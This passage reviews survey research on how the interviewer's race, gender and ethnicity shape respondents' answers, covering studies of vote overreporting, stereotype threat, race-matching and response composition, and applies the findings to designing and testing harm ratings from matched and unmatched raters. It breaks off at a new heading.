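Sundström and Stockemer found that 31% of men and 42% of women very strongly supported equal chances when the interviewer was a man, compared with 46% of men and 53% of women when the interviewer was a woman. In these raw figures, the interviewer's gender made more difference than the respondent's. With country, education and other traits held constant, support was about 10 points higher among men and 8 points higher among women when a woman asked. They found no such effect on trust in the president or views of the national economy.

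An interviewer's age can affect answers on subjects where respondents can easily guess that older people disapprove. *The effect of interviewer-respondent age difference on the reporting of sexual activity* covers household health surveys in 21 countries. In most of them, both women and men were less likely to report ever having had sex if the interviewer was at least ten years older.

### Larger effects between political rivals

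*Who's Asking?* (Adida, Ferree and colleagues, 2016) examined whether people in 14 African countries answered survey questions differently when they shared the interviewer's ethnicity. The researchers collected the ethnic identities of more than 1,100 Afrobarometer interviewers and matched them to about 33,000 interviews. In Kenya, for example, 35% of respondents expressed trust in people from other ethnic groups when the interviewer came from another group, compared with 26% when the interviewer came from their own.

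The survey organisers did not assign interviewers at random. In South Africa, 82% of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer, while random assignment would have given fewer than 5%. Adida and colleagues therefore adjusted for region, the ethnic groups of respondent and interviewer, and the language of the interview. Most of their results also held when they compared only interviews by the same interviewer. Refusals don't seem to explain the effects, because people declined questions or answered "don't know" at about the same rate, 2.7%, whether or not the interviewer shared their ethnicity.

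The average effects were modest and only partly followed the rule about visible traits. The largest was on an ethnic question, whether the government treats the respondent's group unfairly. Answers to other ethnic questions hardly changed, but answers to some questions about democracy and the president did. Questions about the president's performance are partly ethnic too, because in many of these countries people associate him with one ethnic group.

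The interviewer's group generally affected answers more when the interviewer and respondent came from groups with a history of political competition. Between Black and white South Africans, the effects were up to ten times the 14-country average. Among white South Africans, 45% of those interviewed by a Black person said that life was better than under apartheid, compared with 17% of those interviewed by a white person.

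### When respondents misjudge the interviewer

An interviewer's race can influence an answer in this way only if the respondent notices or guesses it, and many people guess wrong over the telephone. At the end of a 2016 survey of 3,769 US adults on race relations, interviewers asked respondents to guess the interviewer's race or ethnicity. According to Pew Research Center's *Many poll respondents guess wrong on their interviewer's race or ethnicity*, 49% guessed wrong, 40% guessed right and the rest gave no guess. Respondents were right about 70% of the time with white interviewers, 51% with Black interviewers, 43% with Hispanic interviewers and 3% with Asian interviewers.

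Gallup found a higher figure, 68%, in one of its own telephone surveys on race. Such figures depend on the racial mix of the interviewers, because a respondent who always guesses "white" will usually be right if most of the interviewers are white.

When respondents misjudge an interviewer's race, comparisons based on the interviewer's actual race understate the effect of perceived race. In *Racial Attitudes and Race of Interviewer Item Non-Response*, Barreto, Collingwood and colleagues (2015) analysed 357 telephone interviews with white voters in Washington State. Only 20% of respondents with a Black interviewer said the interviewer was Black, compared with fewer than 1% of those with a white interviewer. If believing the interviewer was Black shifted answers by 20 points, a comparison based on actual race would show a gap of only about 4 points, because so few respondents held that belief.

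When the interviewer was Black, 45% of the white voters answered "don't know" or refused to guess the interviewer's race, compared with 32% when the interviewer was white. Barreto and colleagues suspect that some of them had guessed "Black" but were reluctant to say so, since their racial attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who did say it. The evidence is thin because only 28 people called their interviewer Black. On whether Black people are more violent than white people, those 28 differed from the "don't know" group by 0.69 on the statistical model's scale, almost as much as the people who called their interviewer white (0.73). The smaller difference was not statistically significant, largely because the group was so small.

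Analysing answers by the interviewer's perceived race can also mislead, because researchers can't randomly assign what respondents believe about an interviewer. People who think an unfamiliar voice sounds Black may already differ in their racial attitudes from people who think the same voice sounds white.

### Politeness, norms and what comes to mind

One explanation is politeness. Pew Research Center describes respondents as reluctant to offend the "polite stranger" who has called them by expressing hostility towards that person's race. *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, an analysis of US national election surveys, supports this. Black respondents expressed much more warmth towards white people when the interviewer was white, but the interviewer's race did not change how warmly they spoke of Black people, a topic on which their answers could not have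 offended a white interviewer.

*The Direction of Race of Interviewer Effects Among African-Americans* draws on a 1984 national survey of Black Americans and interprets their answers to white interviewers as deference, in which people hide their political beliefs because they feel intimidated. On this interpretation, answers that look polite may come from fear of the consequences of honesty rather than a wish to avoid an awkward moment.

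Respondents may also conform to what they believe the interviewer's group considers normal, even when they belong to that group themselves. Sudman and Bradburn suggest that Black respondents may give a Black interviewer answers more militant than their real views because they think the interviewer expects such answers. Sundström and Stockemer suggest that a man talking to another man may exaggerate his preference for male leaders. In their data, the interviewer's gender affected men's answers less when their wives were in the room, so respondents may also adjust their answers to others who are listening.

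Another possibility is that the interviewer's presence changes what people think about before they answer. Schuman and Converse proposed that many attitudes are loosely formed, and that the interviewer's race can settle them in a direction that respondents themselves did not know beforehand. Adida and colleagues similarly suggest that someone may actually feel better about the president while talking to a person from another group, in which case the respondent is not hiding a truer opinion.

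Some results are hard to explain as politeness. White respondents in Pew Research Center's survey were more likely to report that they had suffered racial discrimination if they thought the interviewer was Black (36%) rather than white (24%). This answer seems unlikely to please a Black interviewer, but the conversation may have reminded respondents of their own grievances. Black South Africans were more critical of the president, who was Black, and more likely to say they had gone without food when the interviewer was white. Adida and colleagues speculate that these respondents wanted to remind white people that inequality had continued after apartheid.

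Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the average answers given to each kind of interviewer alone. They also need something to check the answers against, such as official records of who voted.

### Race-matching in practice

Some survey organisations respond to these effects by matching interviewers to respondents. *Race-Matching* (Cobb, Boland-Perez and LeBaron, 2008) describes this practice in a telephone survey that a University of Arkansas centre began in 2003 on relations between Black and white residents. When interviewers could tell from a respondent's voice that the person was of the other race, they stopped and passed the call to a colleague. One interviewer recalled asking people to hold on while she found "someone of your race" to ask the questions.

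Cobb and colleagues talked to 13 of the interviewers. Some thought respondents opened up once they recognised a match. But one Black interviewer disliked hearing "You're one of us" from respondents who assumed she agreed with them, and others felt the procedure split the staff by race. The researchers recommend telling every respondent about the match at the start, in standard wording. This would give everyone the same cue but also make it stronger.

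Barreto and colleagues advise matching interviewers to respondents where possible because they say it reduces interviewer effects. Sudman and Bradburn disagree. If every respondent has a matched interviewer, there are no unmatched interviews for comparison, so an effect could remain undetected. They suggest that the true answer, if there is one, may lie somewhere between what people tell matched and unmatched interviewers. They propose instead randomly assigning respondents to matched or unmatched interviewers, measuring the difference in their answers, and reporting it if it is large.

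Little evidence has since emerged in favor of matching. The review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* found hardly any sign that matching improves response rates or validity, and adds that it may make results from different studies harder to compare. In 2021, *Does interviewer gender influence a mother’s response to household surveys*, a study in Bihar, India, still described the effect of matching on accuracy as much debated. Respondents don't all want a match either. In two telephone health surveys of African American adults, reported in *Ethnic Identity, Questionnaire Content, and the Dilemma of Race Matching in Surveys*, preferences for the interviewer's race varied with people's ethnic identity and with how much of the survey concerned race.

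### Animated and AI interviewers

Online annotation is more like a web survey than an in-person interview. Conrad and colleagues ran a web survey in which an animated head asked the questions aloud. They recorded the voices and facial movements of professional interviewers and put the same movements on Black, white, male and female faces, so that differences in facial movement could not explain the results. The 1,735 respondents, half Black and half white, each answered questions from one of 16 heads.

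The race of the face changed some answers. When the face was white, more respondents said that they were "strongly", rather than "not strongly", opposed to preferring Black people in hiring and promotion. This is a smaller change than switching between support and opposition. The gender of the face had no effect, even though six of the questions were about men and women.

Afterwards, respondents chose a head for an imaginary future interview. Among Black respondents, 79% chose a head of their own race, as did 52% of white respondents, and those who did had also reported more polarised racial attitudes. If raters could choose between requesters in the same way, different requesters would attract different kinds of rater, and differences between those raters could be mistaken for an interviewer effect.

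Biswas, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!*, varied the race and gender of an AI agent that conducted simulated job interviews. Neither significantly affected the interviewees' overall experience. This result does not conflict with Conrad and colleagues', because the researchers measured outcomes such as perceived fairness and privacy, not whether people changed their answers to questions about race or gender.

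### What carries over to harm ratings

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to safety rating. Most were measured in conversations, many face to face, and several in places with severe racial conflict. A rater who clicks through posts on a web page has less reason to spare anyone's feelings or fear a reaction.

The identity of the person running a survey may affect answers even when respondents fill in an anonymous questionnaire on their own. In a study by Summers and Hammonds that Sudman and Bradburn describe, white students who did this admitted more racial prejudice if the person running the session was white than if that person was Black. A requester's name or photograph could give raters a similar cue.

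The rule about visible traits also predicts how raters would respond to a requester. If raters adjust to a requester who seems to be Black, their ratings should change most on posts about Black people and little on posts about, say, elderly people. But the rule doesn't help explain why matched raters judge differently from others. Raters who know more about their own group would also differ from others mainly on posts about that group, so a gap confined to those posts could come from either knowledge or pressure.

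Raters' beliefs about the requester matter more than the requester's actual identity. Raters often know almost nothing about the requester, and they may guess differently. Dataset builders can ask raters who they thought the requester was and what answers they thought that person wanted, but only after the last item, because asking earlier would itself give raters a cue.

Sudman and Bradburn found that interviewers influenced people's answers when those people had not reached a firm position. A cue from whoever requests the ratings should therefore change ratings of ambiguous posts, such as the hometown post, more than ratings of open slurs.

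## Interviewer studies that tested why answers changed

Survey researchers cannot verify what people say about their racial attitudes, so some asked instead about facts they could check, such as whether someone had voted. Others looked at who had agreed to be interviewed.

### False claims of having voted

US election officials keep public records of who voted, so researchers can check whether survey respondents who say they voted actually did. According to *Vote Overreporting While Black* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2021), the rate of overreporting, or falsely claiming to have voted, has ranged from 8% to 21% in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of academic surveys.

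Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988), in *The Effects of Race of the Interviewer on Measures of Electoral Participation by Blacks*, compared Black respondents' answers with voting records. Nonvoters were more likely to falsely say they had voted when the interviewer was Black. But people who met a Black interviewer before the election were also more likely to vote. The interview may have encouraged them, or Black interviewers may have worked in areas where more people were going to vote anyway. Without the records, the researchers could not have told the extra votes from the extra false claims.

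The false claims contradict social distance theory, which predicts more honest answers when interviewer and respondent are alike. Suppose that 60 of 100 Black respondents voted. If 10 of the 40 nonvoters would tell a white interviewer that they voted, and 16 would tell a Black interviewer the same, measured turnout would be 70% with white interviewers and 76% with Black ones. Anyone who assumes that matched interviews are more honest would choose 76%, which is further from the true 60%.

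Jenkins and colleagues tested two reasons why Black respondents might overreport voting to a Black interviewer. One is linked fate, the sense that what happens to Black people as a group will affect one's own life. The other is pressure to conform to a norm among Black Americans that one should vote. They found support for the norm explanation, and concluded that matching interviewers to respondents by race may greatly inflate reported Black turnout in surveys.

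The ANES did not assign interviewers at random, so the Black respondents who met Black interviewers may have differed from other Black respondents. Checking answers against records identifies false claims, but it doesn't show whether the people who met Black interviewers were already more inclined to exaggerate.

Matched raters could feel a similar pressure. If migrants expect one another to call out hostile posts, a migrant who thinks other migrants will see the ratings may give the hometown post a 4 while privately thinking it deserves a 3. The rating would reflect the group's norm rather than what this rater knows or believes.

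### Counting errors among the people who could make them

*Vote Overreporting While Black* cites an estimate that Black respondents overreport voting by as much as 9 points more than white respondents. Part of such a gap can come from counting false claims as a share of all respondents, because only nonvoters can falsely claim to have voted. If two groups are equally honest, and a quarter of the nonvoters in each claim to have voted, a group with 40 nonvoters per 100 people will produce 10 false claims and a group with 20 will produce 5.

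*Measurement and Mismeasurement of the Validity of the Self-reported Vote* therefore recommends measuring false claims as a share of actual nonvoters. By this measure, Black respondents in the 1980 ANES were only slightly more likely than white respondents to misreport. In *Race and Turnout in U.S. Elections*, Deufel and Kedar (2010) estimated that Black turnout was almost 20 points below white turnout in the 1992 and 1996 presidential elections, which left a larger share of Black respondents able to overreport. They also found that Black respondents overreported more, other things being equal.

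The same mistake is possible with harm ratings. If matched raters see more harmless posts than unmatched raters, they will produce more false alarms even if they are just as accurate. Researchers should divide each group's false alarms by the number of harmless posts it saw.

False answers can also mislead researchers about causes. Cassel (2017) compared models of Black turnout based on self-reported votes with models based on validated votes. She found that studies had overemphasised the importance of taking part in Black churches. If churchgoers feel more pressure to say they voted, church attendance will appear to raise turnout more than it does. Similarly, if activists feel more pressure to report harm, activism will seem to make raters better at recognising it.

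### Pressure without an interviewer

Most raters never speak to anyone, so it matters whether people also give false answers online. Hanmer, Banks and White studied this after the 2010 midterm elections in *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*. In a web survey, they randomly gave 2,517 American adults one of three versions of a question about voting. The first was the standard ANES question. The second added that some people who say they voted did not. The third said that election officials keep public records and that the researchers would check answers against them.

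The third version adapts the *bogus pipeline*, a psychology technique in which researchers convince people that they can find out the truth, for example with a lie detector. In this version, the researchers did check whether people's answers were true.

| Version of the question | Nonvoters who claimed a vote | All answers that agreed with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.8% | 85.5% |
| "Some people who say they voted did not" (paraphrased) | Just over 20% | 87.1% |
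| "We will check the records" (paraphrased) | 17.2% | 89.6% |

The warning about records reduced false claims by 7.6 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The milder hint reduced them by 4.8 points, which was not (p = 0.123).

The warning made answers more accurate, and didn't simply make everyone less willing to say they had voted. If it had made honest voters doubt themselves, more of them would have denied voting. With the standard question, 14.5% of all answers disagreed with the records and 11.8% were false claims of voting, so about 2.7% came from people who denied a vote they had cast. With the warning, that share was about 2.4%.

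Hanmer and colleagues argue that some of the pressure is internal, because people who think of themselves as voters want to keep thinking so even when no one is listening. Raters who think of themselves as opponents of racism might likewise give a post a high harm rating on an anonymous web page. But the experiment doesn't show that pressure caused all the false claims, because people who expect a check may also try harder to remember. The records can also be wrong about who voted, since the researchers counted anyone they couldn't find in them as a nonvoter. Among people they could identify as registered, the warning had the same effect of 7.6 points, but the estimate was less certain because the group was smaller (p = 0.076).

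Respondents may also feel pressure from the sender's name on a questionnaire. *Testing the Race-Of-Institution Effect on Misreporting Electoral Behavior* (1996) describes a mail survey designed to test whether people misreport voting differently to a traditionally Black university than to a traditionally white one in the same southern US city. Researchers could test raters the same way by putting different requesters' names on identical tasks.

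Warning raters that their answers will be checked would work only for questions with checkable answers, such as whether people in a certain hostile forum use "recognizable" to mean "without migrants". If researchers said they would check a harm rating that has no answer key, raters would conclude that the researchers had a correct rating in mind, and might try to guess it.

### Factual questions and stereotype threat

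Answers to factual questions don't always reflect what people know. In *Stereotype Threat and Race of Interviewer Effects in a Survey on Political Knowledge*, Davis and Silver (2003) asked people in Michigan seven factual questions about politics in a survey with 954 interviews. Black respondents got fewer answers right when the interviewer was white. Differences in education and gender did not explain the gap.

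Davis and Silver drew on the theory of *stereotype threat*. In this theory, people who know of a negative stereotype about their group's ability feel pressure to disprove it, which makes them perform worse. A Black respondent who suspects that a white interviewer expects ignorance may miss a question they could otherwise answer because they are anxious, not because they want to please anyone or hide an opinion.

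The researchers also told some respondents, chosen at random, that the questions were "a kind of test". If stereotype threat explains the gap, the word "test" should lower Black respondents' scores more when the interviewer is white. Random assignment makes this comparison cleaner than the one between interviewers, who may have reached different kinds of people. But equal scores under the two introductions would not rule out stereotype threat, because seven factual questions in a row feel like a test whatever the interviewer calls them. Later researchers cite the study for the gap between interviewers, not for a difference between introductions.

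That gap is hard to estimate precisely from a survey like this. About 14% of Michigan's residents are Black, so a sample of 954 that mirrored the state would include only about 130 Black respondents, divided between Black and white interviewers.

Matching appears to have had opposite effects on accuracy in these two lines of research. Black respondents made more false claims about voting when the interviewer was Black, but they gave more correct answers about politics. The effect depends on which pressures the question creates, so a survey firm can't assume that matching will make answers more or less accurate.

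A quiz on coded phrases could therefore mismeasure how much different groups of raters know. Suppose migrants get 70% of the questions right and people born in the country get 50%. If the instructions say that people born in the country often miss these meanings, some of them may become anxious or give up early, and the 20-point gap will overstate the difference in knowledge. To test for this, researchers can randomly give half of each group an introduction that calls the quiz a test of understanding, and the other half one that calls it a list of phrases they may or may not have seen. If the gap is 20 points with the first introduction and 10 with the second, the framing accounts for half of the 20-point gap.

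### When interviewers judge what respondents know

The respondents' anxiety may not be the only reason they scored lower with white interviewers. Interviewers decide how long to wait for an answer and whether a nearly correct one counts. They may also form different impressions of equally informed people.

*Biased Interviewer Assessments of Respondent Knowledge Based on Perceptions of Skin Tone* (2022) examined such impressions in the 2012 ANES. After each interview, the interviewer rated how politically informed the respondent seemed, from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"), with no instructions about how to decide. The analysis included 205 Black respondents with a white interviewer and 255 with a Black one. White interviewers rated Black respondents 0.44 points lower than Black interviewers did before the election and 0.67 points lower after it. These differences remained after the researchers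 adjusted for answers to factual questions, education, age and several other traits.

The adjustment may even make the difference look too small, because it treats people with the same score as equally informed. If Black respondents get fewer answers right with white interviewers, as they did in Michigan, then someone who scores 4 with a white interviewer probably knows more than someone who scores 4 with a Black interviewer.

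This study comes unusually close to testing matched raters. The interviewers used a vague five-point scale to judge people from their own group or another one, and the factual questions provided a partial check on those ratings. But the difference between interviewers doesn't show which of them were wrong. The researchers attribute it to bias among white interviewers, but Black interviewers who were too generous would produce the same gap. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what rating a given number of correct answers deserves.

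The ratings also correlated less strongly with factual knowledge for Black respondents (0.41) than for white respondents (0.54). A survey that drops factual questions to avoid stereotype threat and relies on interviewers' impressions instead would replace one bias with another. Automatic scoring avoids interviewer bias in a quiz about coded phrases.

### Who agreed to the interview

An interviewer can also affect a survey's results before asking any questions. If people are more willing to talk to someone of their own race, Black interviewers will interview more Black people, which produces a composition effect.

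Kim and colleagues looked for an effect of the interviewer's race in 36 telephone polls from the 2008 presidential campaign, conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post, CBS News and the New York Times, and Gallup. They had 223,420 interviews with registered voters. Among respondents interviewed by Black interviewers, 43.9% said they would vote for Barack Obama, compared with 42.0% among those interviewed by white interviewers. Black people made up 8.2% of the respondents whom Black interviewers reached and 6.7% of those whom white interviewers reached.

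The researchers then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Here the intermediate step was the respondent's race:

1. With the polling organisation held constant, having a Black interviewer was associated with about 1.0 point more support for Obama.
2. About 0.8 points came from differences in the racial makeup of the respondents.
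3. Before rounding, that was 78% of the effect. The remaining 0.2 points or so could reflect changed answers.

The 78% therefore applies to a gap of 1.0 point, not the raw gap of 1.9 points. Much of the rest of the raw gap reflects differences between the organisations. Black interviewers conducted 37.4% of the ABC/Washington Post interviews but 9.7% of Gallup's, and Gallup also found less support for Obama.

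Some respondents may still have adjusted their answers early in the campaign. The raw gap between interviewers fell from 3 points in March to half a point in October. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to a weakening link between respondents' race and their vote. But by their estimates, the difference in recruitment accounted for about 0.5 points of support for Obama in March and 0.4 in November, while the interviewer effect fell from about 1.3 points to roughly zero. The weakening link can explain little of that fall. Undecided respondents may have been easier to influence, as the researchers had expected. But the evidence is weak because the decline was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

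A larger problem is that Kim and colleagues had no data on people who refused to take part or hung up partway. They inferred from who completed the interviews that people had responded differently to Black and white interviewers. They also didn't know which interviewer had made any earlier calls to the same person, or who worked which shifts. If Black interviewers worked more evenings and Black voters were easier to reach in the evening, the results would look much the same even if no one had refused because of the interviewer's race.

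Data on refusals would also show whether Black and white interviewers ended up interviewing people with different views, even within the same race. White voters who disliked Obama may have been more likely to hang up on a Black interviewer. The white voters who stayed on the line would then favour him more, and the analysis would count that difference as changed answers because it adjusted for race but not for willingness to talk.

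The study of the 2008 polls shows that recruitment can produce a small gap, but not that it explains most interviewer effects. The gap in support for Douglas Wilder in Virginia was much larger and appeared among white voters alone, so differences in how many Black people took part could not have caused it.

Pollsters routinely weight some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, for example when it has too many or too few Black respondents. Kim and colleagues warn that weighting can also magnify the effect of changed answers. Black respondents were more likely to have Black interviewers, so giving Black respondents more weight also gives more weight to any answers they adjusted for those interviewers.

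Changes in interviewers can also create a false trend. In the ANES, Black respondents seemed to feel less close to other Black people in 1984 than in 1976, but *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes* traced the apparent decline to changes in the interviewers' racial makeup. Similarly, a developer that changes recruiters between two rounds of rating could mistake a change in the raters for a change in how harmful its model is.

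### Recording which raters decline

*The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* distinguishes between declining an interview, declining a particular question and giving an untrue answer. The equivalents for raters are turning down the job, skipping a post and entering a rating they don't believe. A dataset that contains only completed ratings can't show who turned down the job.

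Suppose half of the migrants on a rating platform would give the hometown post 4.5 on average and the other half would give it 3.5. A notice worded "rate social media posts" attracts 20% of each half, so the average rating is 4.0. A notice worded "migrants needed to identify hatred of migrants" attracts 30% of the first half and 10% of the second, which raises the average to 4.25 even though no one's rating has changed.

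To detect this, the requester needs to record how many people saw each notice, how many accepted and how many left after reading the instructions, along with any data the platform already has about them. Weighting by age or politics can correct for differences in those traits, but not for unmeasured attitudes. It is safer to send everyone the same notice and randomly assign the instructions only after they accept. The wording then can't affect who signs up, though it can still affect who stays.

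Even then, the requester should count the people who leave under each set of instructions. Hanmer and colleagues did so in their voting experiment, where one person dropped out after the standard question, four after the milder hint and three after the warning about records. So few dropouts among more than 2,500 people could not have produced the fall in false claims.

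## Testing whether matched raters know more

If matched raters give different ratings because they are better informed, they should be better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones that look similar. Giving unmatched raters the information they lacked should also move their ratings towards those of matched raters.

### Accuracy and readiness to flag

d′ and criterion come from signal detection theory, which assumes that every post leaves a rater with an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful posts seem more harmful on average than harmless look-alikes, but impressions vary, so some harmless posts seem more harmful than some harmful ones. The rater flags any post whose impression exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of post, measured in standard deviations.

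Nobody can observe these impressions, but researchers can estimate d′ and the criterion from two percentages. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of harmful posts a rater flags. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of look-alikes the rater flags.

- **d′** = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- **Criterion** = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. A higher criterion means the rater is more reluctant to flag.

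| Raters | Harmful posts flagged | Look-alikes flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 60% | 13% | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| Matched, if only the criterion differs | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Matched, if they know more | 80% | 13% | 1.97 | 0.14 |

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts, the unmatched raters flag 73 posts and the matched raters in the second row flag 110. That is a large matching gap, but d′ is nearly the same. These matched raters catch 20 more harmful posts but also wrongly flag 17 more harmless ones, and the unmatched raters could get nearly the same result just by lowering their criterion. The matched raters in the third row catch the same 20 extra posts with no extra false alarms, so they are better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

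The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of harmful posts vary as much as impressions of harmless ones. Researchers who collect ratings on a five-point scale can avoid this assumption. They calculate the hit and false-alarm rates four times, counting a post as flagged if it scores 5, then at least 4, at least 3 and at least 2. If matched raters have a higher hit rate at every false-alarm rate, they are better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, wherever they set their criterion.

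Careful reading also raises d′, so a test should include posts about other groups. If the matched raters do better on those too, they are better raters in general, and their membership of the target group may not contribute to their higher d′.

### Hints in existing ratings

Most annotation studies have no answer key beyond the raters' own opinions, so they can't measure d′. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to having an answer key, because 123 social media users labeled the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six other people then guessed what each author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

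The similar raters found 39% of the emotions that authors had reported, compared with 35% for the other raters. Their choices were also correct slightly more often (32% compared with 30%), so they seem to have been slightly better at the task rather than merely ticking more boxes. The advantage is small, though, and recognising an emotion is different from judging harm. The five AI models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did better than either group of raters.

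Ratings of hate speech offer weaker evidence. *Variationist* (2024), which presents a software tool for comparing texts, includes an example using the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. In that example, the word "gay" was a stronger sign of a "hate" label when the rater was straight than when the rater was not. Straight raters may sometimes flag harmless text just because it contains the word, which would lower their d′. There is no answer key, so they could also have been right more often.

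*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) analysed 44,813 ratings from the same corpus, all of comments about people of colour. White raters' scores rose more with openly hostile language, such as words for attack and disease, while scores from raters of colour rose more with material that depended on context. This is roughly what the knowledge explanation predicts, and it fits the *STAR* raters' written reasons, in which matched raters objected more often to allusions. But the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left over after accounting for the content and the rater's race, and the groups of words behind it changed when the researchers switched to another language model.

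Munir and colleagues used posts for which knowledge should matter most. They recruited 52 people with experience relevant to the posts, such as having migrated, and 52 without it, and found no significant difference between the two groups' harm ratings (p = 0.61). Just over half of each group had first talked to a chatbot about their own lives. These conversations raised ratings by 0.40 points among people without the relevant experience, so they may have hidden a small gap between the groups. The researchers wrote every post to carry an exclusionary meaning and included no harmless look-alikes, so the study could not show whether either group was better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

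### Knowledge of history and perceptions of racism

The closest test in psychology is of the *Marley hypothesis*, the idea that white Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about past racism. It is named after a Bob Marley song about knowing one's history. *The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013) tested this idea with white students at a midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities.

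*The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception of Racism* (Nelson, 2010), an earlier and more detailed version of the study, reports that 230 white and 79 Black students judged 30 statements about Black history as true or false. Some statements described documented events, such as the assassination of the civil rights activist Medgar Evers. Others were made up, such as the shooting of a man who tried to integrate professional football. Nelson included the false statements because Black students might have a "yes schema", a readiness to believe any report of racism, which would lead them to accept false reports as well as true ones.

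| Statements about racism | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Documented events called true | 75% | 50% |
| Invented events called true | 30% | 31% |
| Average d′ | 1.44 | 0.62 |

(Nelson calculated d′ for each student and then averaged, so the figures differ from what the two percentages would give. She counted only answers in which the student was at least moderately confident.)

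Black students recognised more of the real events and mistook no more of the fake ones for real. Their lead was even larger on statements about Black achievements (1.47 versus 0.41), which also suggests that they knew more, not that they were more suspicious.

Students then rated how far 14 present-day situations were due to racism. Black students gave higher ratings, as did students who did better on the quiz. Controlling for quiz performance reduced the association between race and perceived systemic racism from 0.53 to 0.43. For isolated incidents, such as a waiter who serves the only person of colour last, the association fell from 0.36 to 0.27. Historical knowledge could account for about a fifth of the racial difference in perceptions of systemic racism and a quarter of the difference for isolated incidents.

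Even that share is uncertain. Most or all of the Black students attended different universities from the white students, and Nelson notes that many historically Black colleges require courses in African American studies. Students also received the questionnaire from an experimenter of their own race, so the two groups may have felt different pressures. The study found that Black students were better informed about history, but it could not show that their judgments about the present were more accurate, because the 14 situations, unlike the quiz, had no right answers.

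Later evidence for the knowledge gap is mixed. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring history, denying racism*, found the gap again among Black and white students at one racially diverse university, so differences between institutions could not explain it. Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, ran two replications at another institution in another region. In both, the gap was far smaller than in the earlier studies and not statistically significant, so it could not account for differences in perceived racism. The researchers suggest that the gap may depend on where people live and study.

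Knowledge also varies within a group. *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism than Democrats* (Dolan, 2022) describes a 2022 study by Zell and Lesick in which 463 white Americans took a similar quiz. Republicans tended to score lower than Democrats, and people with lower scores perceived less racism. A developer comparing Black and white raters could therefore find a larger knowledge gap if the white raters are mostly Republicans than if they are Democrats. Measuring what the available raters know makes more sense than inferring it from their group.

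### Choosing posts

A good test needs posts that a knowledgeable reader can classify and an uninformed reader may get wrong. Munir and colleagues' second criterion for choosing posts is useful here because it requires that people with direct experience would plausibly interpret a post differently from other readers, not just mind it more.

Coded phrases are one source of test items. A *dog whistle* is an expression with a hostile meaning for some listeners and an innocent one for everyone else. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) lists 340 of them, mostly from the United States, drawn from academic work, journalism, blogs and community-run wikis. Researchers should pair each coded use with an ordinary use of the same words. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) gives the example of "Wakanda", the fictional country in the *Black Panther* comics and films. Some racist posts use "Wakandans" in place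 of a slur, while plenty of other posts are about the film.

To test whether matched raters know more, the posts must not reveal a coded term's meaning through the surrounding words. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, studied the use of company names as code for ethnic groups, as in "Skypes and googles must be expelled from our homelands". They asked people to spot hateful uses without telling them the hidden meanings. The annotators' agreement score was 0.87 for posts from an extremist network and 0.68 for posts found by keyword. Agreement doesn't prove the annotators were right, but a reader hardly needs to know the code to see that the writer of the example wants a group expelled. Matched and unmatched raters would probably do equally well on such a post.

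Reclaimed slurs can also serve as test cases, since the same word may be friendly between two members of a group and hostile from a stranger. But members disagree about these words, so the test should include only cases in which the speaker's intention is clear from the record. Indirect references, such as the gift of a clock in *Pluralis v0.1*, are easier to check because the taboos behind them are documented.

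### Building an answer key

Nelson's quiz had a simple answer key because historians can establish whether an event took place. Nobody can look up how harmful a post is, but researchers can often establish how its author used a phrase. One copy of the hometown post might come from a forum thread about deporting migrants, and another from a residents' campaign against tower blocks. The answer key records each copy's source. Raters see a shorter extract, with enough surrounding text for an informed reader to tell the two apart.

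A glossary of dog whistles isn't enough for this test. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) used language models to collect posts in which dog whistles had their coded meaning, and checked 400 of them by hand. The glossary's coded meaning was right for 85.3% of those posts. In some of the others, the word was a dog whistle for something else. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a coded attack on Muslims, but some posts used it for liberals.

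Such errors make real differences in knowledge look smaller. The matched raters who flag 80% of harmful posts and 13% of harmless ones have a d′ of 1.97, and the unmatched raters who flag 60% and 13% have a d′ of 1.38, a gap of 0.59. If 15% of the posts that the key lists as harmful are in fact harmless, the measured values fall to about 1.65 and about 1.20, and the gap shrinks to 0.45.

People still have to judge whether the evidence for each post is convincing. To keep one group's opinion from defining the key, researchers can:

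1. recruit judges from inside and outside the target group, none of whom will be raters in the test;
2. show every judge the full evidence, including the source and the author's other posts;
3. have them decide separately whether the author used the phrase in its hostile sense; and
4. drop posts on which the two sets of judges disagree.

Dropping posts may remove some that outsiders misjudge even with the evidence in front of them, so the researchers can also score all the raters twice on the full set, once against each set of judges' answers. If matched raters have a higher d′ only when matched judges supply the answers, the advantage may only reflect opinions they share with those judges.

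### Giving unmatched raters background notes

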